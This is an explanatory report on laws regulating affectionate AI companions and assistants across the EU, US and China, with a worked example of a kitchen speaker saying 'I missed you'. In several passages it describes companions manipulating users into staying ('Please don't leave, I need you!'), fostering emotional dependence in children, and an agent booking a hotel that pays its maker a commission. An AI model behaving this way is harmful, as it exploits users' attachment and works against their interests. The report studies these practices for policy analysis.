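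Under the Character.ai sale, users can keep their companions only if a company they never chose gets their most intimate conversations. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported in November that the chats would move without users' further agreement and that promises about their privacy would end when the sale closed. Users who object can delete their accounts, but they would lose their companions. The court could soften this choice by requiring the buyer to ask each user before taking over their chats and to keep the old privacy promises to those who stay.

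## What the law requires of humanlike assistants

Character.ai's users depend on a bankruptcy court because hardly any laws covered AI companions until recently. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service in May that very few countries had proposed such laws and that the EU had no specific rules. Governments have moved quickly since then, but many of their measures are still proposals.

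Suppose that, after a quiet day, a smart speaker in a family's kitchen says "I missed you yesterday" to a nine-year-old boy and later to his 80-year-old grandmother. A critic could object that the sentence deceives them, manipulates them or encourages them to depend on the speaker. The oldest relevant laws deal with deception, but they fit this case awkwardly because both listeners know they are talking to a machine.

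### Telling people that it is a machine

California passed a law on undisclosed bots in September 2018, four months after Google demonstrated Duplex, and it has been in force since July 2019. The law forbids using a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Using a bot that identifies itself is allowed. The law probably wouldn't have covered Duplex, because it applies to websites and apps, not phone calls, and what Duplex said about the haircut it was booking was true.

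Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, imposes a broader duty. Companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, whether or not the company is selling anything or means to deceive. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The duty doesn't apply where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as it would be to most people who own a smart speaker. However, under the Act's preamble, providers should take age and disability into account when a product is intended for people who are vulnerable because of them, so a talking toy may need a notice even if a smart speaker doesn't.

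New York and California have laws specifically for AI companions. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The operator must tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues.

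California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must tell adults that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person might think it is. They must always tell users they know to be minors, and remind them every three hours to take a break. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which may protect people more than the notices do. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

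The three-hour wait for a reminder is far longer than even the heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged in a day. Most companion users also already know they are talking to an AI, and the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not change how cared for people felt. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement. An assistant can comply with all of these laws while telling users that it is an AI and that it missed them.

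### Banning manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

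The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what critics dislike about warm assistants. If a user loses an hour's sleep by talking to June until one in the morning, a court would probably not call that significant. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, concludes that the ban is of limited use against companions because its terms are uncertain and the harm test often excludes psychological injury. That may be a little too pessimistic, since the Act's preamble lists psychological health alongside physical health and money. But someone still has to prove the harm, and the month-long trials found no average effect on health.

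The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply. If a company kept the phrase "I missed you" because that version did better in an A/B test, a regulator would have to decide whether the company had used a manipulative technique on purpose. Lawyers would then have to argue about whether manipulation requires intention, which philosophers already dispute.

Consumer law may offer an easier route. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits undue influence, and *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that it already makes some common addictive interfaces unlawful. According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others also told the European Commission that existing law deals with these harms, so no new law was necessary. Their argument would be stronger if regulators had used the existing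 law to stop such designs.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through it article by article. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar ban that covers only online platforms, while Article 10 would cover every business with an online interface.

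A practice can violate the new ban without causing significant harm. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues also point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, the kind of choice that consumer law protects. A company could then break the law by manipulating users into talking longer, even if they bought nothing. However, lawyers developed the rules on interfaces with screens and buttons in mind, so a court might have to decide whether a voice assistant's sigh is part of an interface.

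The proposal would also ban ten designs in all circumstances, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove each case unfair. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten from a leaked draft. They include making it much harder to cancel than to sign up, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, constantly pressing people to change a decision, and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user. Cute AI's button "still leave cruelly" looks like a clear case of presenting refusal as the wrong choice. "Please don't leave, I need you!" might count as pressing people to change a decision, at least if the companion keeps saying it. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" matches none of the ten, although it kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. To act against that message, a regulator would have to rely on the general ban or wait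 for the Commission to extend the list, which it could do without a new law.

Parts of the proposal address exploitation. Article 13, for instance, would prohibit a company from setting a personal price based on someone's profile if this is reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the person is vulnerable. This could stop a companion app from charging a lonely user $60 a month instead of $20. But a company could avoid the rule by not finding out whether a user is vulnerable, because it wouldn't have to collect extra data to check. The ban on targeted advertising also doesn't go as far as the Commission's impact assessment, which had favoured prohibiting personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability in general.

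It is also unclear whether loneliness makes someone vulnerable under the proposal. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But the text refers to a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but feeling lonely on an ordinary evening probably wouldn't.

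The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most widespread violations. The European Parliament and the member states must first agree on the law, and its rules would apply a year after it enters into force. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026) reports that Germany would rather amend the existing directives.

### An off switch for affection

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions.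 The leaked draft specified interactions in which an AI system simulates a personal relationship to keep people engaged.

For the most part, companies would only have to let people switch such features off. To comply, June might have a setting that removes "I missed you" but keeps the advice about the umbrella. The Commission considered requiring the features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

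Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people came to resent the privacy rules behind them. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. Those respondents already supported EU action, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

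A switch to turn off affection would still help some people, as the self-imposed limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did. But those participants were limiting their use of an app, whereas someone fond of June would have to make June colder and might feel cruel doing it. The people the switch is meant to protect could be the least likely to use it, which is a good reason to have affection off by default.

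Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether companies could use the switch as a defence. A feature might be manipulative under Article 10 even though users can turn it off under Article 17, and the proposal doesn't make clear how the two articles relate.

The proposal also has rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well it would protect consumers who use these agents. An off switch for June's displays of affection wouldn't stop it from booking the £140 hotel that pays June's maker a commission. The buyer would need protection from that conflict of interest whatever tone of voice June used.

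### Curbing dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating users' dependence on these assistants. Five government bodies jointly issued its interim measures on humanlike interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that the measures cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction" by text, images, audio or video. Providers must issue a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up when they detect signs of dependence, and intervene in cases of extreme distress. Users can copy or delete their chat histories, and providers generally need their consent to share the data.

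The measures also ban some conduct outright. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) lists the prohibited activities, which include pandering to users excessively and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage users' real relationships. Providers also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' interests. Unlike the American notices, these bans apply to what the assistant says and does. The same list prohibits content that incites subversion of the state, so providers have duties concerning both emotional dependence and political content. A company that must monitor intimate conversations for signs of dependence could easily monitor them for political dissent too.

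The definition excludes task-oriented services, such as customer service, work assistance, education and research. This keeps unnecessary rules off ordinary tools, but a man who uses a work assistant for spreadsheet formulas may also talk to it about his divorce. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), on the website of Virginia's legislative services agency, argues that lawmakers gain nothing by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the same technology and design features.

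The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, avoids this problem by covering any companion or general chatbot that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) explains how it would work in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Under Article 14, providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and, unless they are micro or small enterprises, monitor them afterwards. A social network or game with such a chatbot could not activate it automatically or encourage minors to use it.

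The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The text of the EU Kids Act is narrower, targeting the design choices that turn companionship into dependence while leaving companionship itself legal.

### Attachment and dependence

Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there and invites them back whenever they feel misunderstood. The child can confide in it and take comfort from it without obvious harm on any one evening, but over months they may come to rely on it and see less of other people.

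If the law judges products by their effects on children, providers will struggle to tell before launch whether they comply. Dependence takes time to develop, and in the trials of adults a month was barely long enough to detect mild attachment. Few parents would agree to a longer trial in which researchers gave half the children the version they suspected of causing harm. The effects also depend on the child, since a design that a 17-year-old finds silly might captivate a 10-year-old.

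Judging the assistant's conduct is more practical. Roeingh places the grey area where a bot gets upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from people. An auditor can test for this in an afternoon by playing a child who says goodbye or mentions a friend's party. Such testing would protect children from the behaviour that is hardest to defend, but it would miss a companion that behaves perfectly in every conversation and still takes up a child's whole evening. Monitoring after launch would have to catch that.

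Roeingh also sees a gap in the proposal because Article 14 doesn't mention training, although a model can learn to sound like a friend without being told to. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the article covers the system's behavior as well as its design features. A provider would therefore be responsible for clingy behavior that its model learned from novels.

### Memory as a bond and a safeguard

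Article 14 would also, by default, stop companions and chatbots from using what they learned in a minor's earlier conversations. The preamble's reasons are that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory also makes a companion seem to know its user. Without it, the kitchen speaker couldn't tell the boy it had been thinking about his football match.

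But suppose the boy tells the speaker one evening that he wants to die, and the next morning asks how many of his grandmother's tablets are dangerous. An assistant with no record of the earlier conversation might treat this as a question about home safety. The proposal therefore allows providers to reuse earlier information where safety requires it.

That exception is sensible but hard to apply. To know which remarks matter for safety, the provider has to analyse everything the child says, which is much of what the ban was meant to prevent. The exception could also let the assistant express affection again, using a safety record to deepen its bond with the child by saying, "I was so worried about you after last night."

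A developer could keep the two uses apart. One program would store a brief warning, with an expiry date, that would make the assistant more careful about tablets and quicker to suggest an adult or a helpline. The program that writes the assistant's side of the conversation would have no access to what the boy had said. A child in distress may still find it painful to explain everything again to an assistant that seemed to understand yesterday.

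The ban would also remove harmless uses of memory. By default, a general chatbot that helps a girl with French couldn't recall which verbs she got wrong last week, even though remembering them has nothing to do with affection. Legislators could allow memory of schoolwork but not of feelings, although the two would be hard to separate because a girl who keeps failing French will probably mention both together.

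### American lawsuits and investigations

Megan Garcia sued Character.ai and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to a character on the platform, and she alleged that the platform's design had made him dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. Conway said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the companies. They did not publish the terms.

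Other plaintiffs can follow the ruling in framing their cases, but because the case settled, no jury decided whether the design had contributed to Setzer's death. A Los Angeles jury did decide a similar question about Meta and YouTube. Companies that make general assistants face similar claims. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* mentions lawsuits families have brought against OpenAI over its product's design.

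The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to chatbots. In January 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project and two other advocacy groups asked it to investigate Replika's maker, Luka, for misleading advertising and for a design that encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.ai, Meta and OpenAI but not Luka, to explain how they test companion chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. The orders don't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the FTC can use them to obtain internal measures of success that outsiders otherwise see only through leaks and lawsuits.

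Privacy regulators have had more concrete results. The Italian authority that acted against Replika in 2023 fined its developer, Luka, €5 million in 2025, partly for inadequate age checks. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and failed to delete data when parents asked.

Members of Congress have proposed several laws. The Senate bill *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures* (US Congress, 2026) came out of committee with an amendment in May. In July, two House Democrats introduced a bill that would require developers to regularly assess whether their chatbots foster emotional dependence and to disable harmful features for minors (Whitford, 2026).

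### The speaker in the kitchen

The table applies each rule to the sentence "I missed you yesterday", as if the family lived in each place in turn.

| Rule | Status | The boy, 9 | His grandmother, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law | In force | Legal, since the speaker is not posing as human to sell anything | The same |
| AI Act, Article 50 | In force | A notice, if the maker intends the speaker for children | Nothing, because it is obviously a machine |
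| New York's companion law | In force | A daily notice, if the speaker counts as a companion | The same |
| California's SB 243 | In force | A notice and break reminders, if the maker knows his age | Nothing, unless she could reasonably think it human |
| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Illegal only if manipulative or exploitative and likely to cause significant harm | The same |
| China's interim measures | In force | Illegal if it induces dependence that damages his relationships | The same |
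| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Illegal if likely to manipulate him | The same, plus an off switch |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | Illegal if likely to create dependence; memory limited by default | Nothing |

SB 243 exempts stand-alone smart speakers unless they sustain a relationship or say things likely to produce an emotional response. A maker could therefore bring its speaker under the law by adding "I missed you", and could regain the exemption by removing it. New York's definition gives makers a similar incentive to leave out memory, because a speaker without it probably doesn't qualify as a companion. These thresholds may change more products than the notices do. In China, a maker might argue that its speaker is a task tool and therefore falls outside the measures.

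None of the American laws in the table prohibits the sentence. In Europe, the boy would get much more protection than his grandmother if both proposals became law. That is reasonable as long as she is as capable as other adults. If she develops dementia and starts staying home because she thinks the speaker gets lonely, she will need the extra protection more than he does, but the KIDS Act will not apply to her.

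The boy and the grandmother also share one device. The maker could have it recognise the boy's voice, which means storing a child's voiceprint, or have it treat everyone in the kitchen as a minor. The second option is simpler and better for privacy, but the grandmother may have liked having a speaker that remembers her sister's name, and she would lose that.

### Objections to these laws

Adults are entitled to choose an affectionate machine, so it is fair to object that China's pop-ups are paternalistic, because they interrupt a conversation when the company makes a judgement about the user's emotional life. The objection has little force against an off switch, which gives the user another choice. It is also hard to call it paternalistic to ban assistants from pleading with a user who says goodbye, because she has already said that she wants to go.

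Critics of regulation would rather rely on parents to protect children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parental controls suit families' differing needs better than bans or sweeping restrictions, and praises a Senate bill for taking this approach. But parents may not know how their children use AI. In a survey reported in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 40 per cent of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers put the figure at 26 per cent. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14 per cent said they confided in it.

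Vague wording is a more serious problem. The British government has said it will restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s on chatbots generally, and a developer could reasonably wonder whether that covers a bedtime story in a gentle voice. A firm facing a fine of 6 per cent of its turnover will tend to remove anything doubtful. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples, as the Digital Fairness Act does with its ten banned designs, though companies may then look for designs that aren't on the list.

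In the United States, companies can also appeal to free speech. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors because it held that games are protected speech, and a company could argue the same about a companion's conversation. Conway's ruling left that question open. Courts generally let states require short factual notices in commerce, which helps explain why American laws rely on them. Courts also let states ban misleading advertising, so states could more easily prohibit "I missed you, and you should upgrade" than "I missed you" in a romance that an adult had set up herself.

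The Commission estimates that the Digital Fairness Act will benefit consumers by €13.7 billion a year and impose recurring costs of €678 million on businesses. The benefit includes the value of lost time, which assumes that people didn't want to spend that time as they did. That is true of the late-night talkers who wished they had stopped, but not of a widower who enjoyed the evening.

A user might also lose something he relies on. Xinhua reports that the Chinese platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their AI agent features shortly before the measures took effect, although it doesn't say that the measures were the reason. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on children's companions because he feared it would amount to a ban on conversational AI for minors. Replika's users were distressed in 2023 when their companions suddenly turned cold, and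 a law with a short deadline could have the same effect on millions of people at once. Legislators could limit the harm by banning specific behaviour, such as making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and by giving companies time to warn existing users before their companions change.
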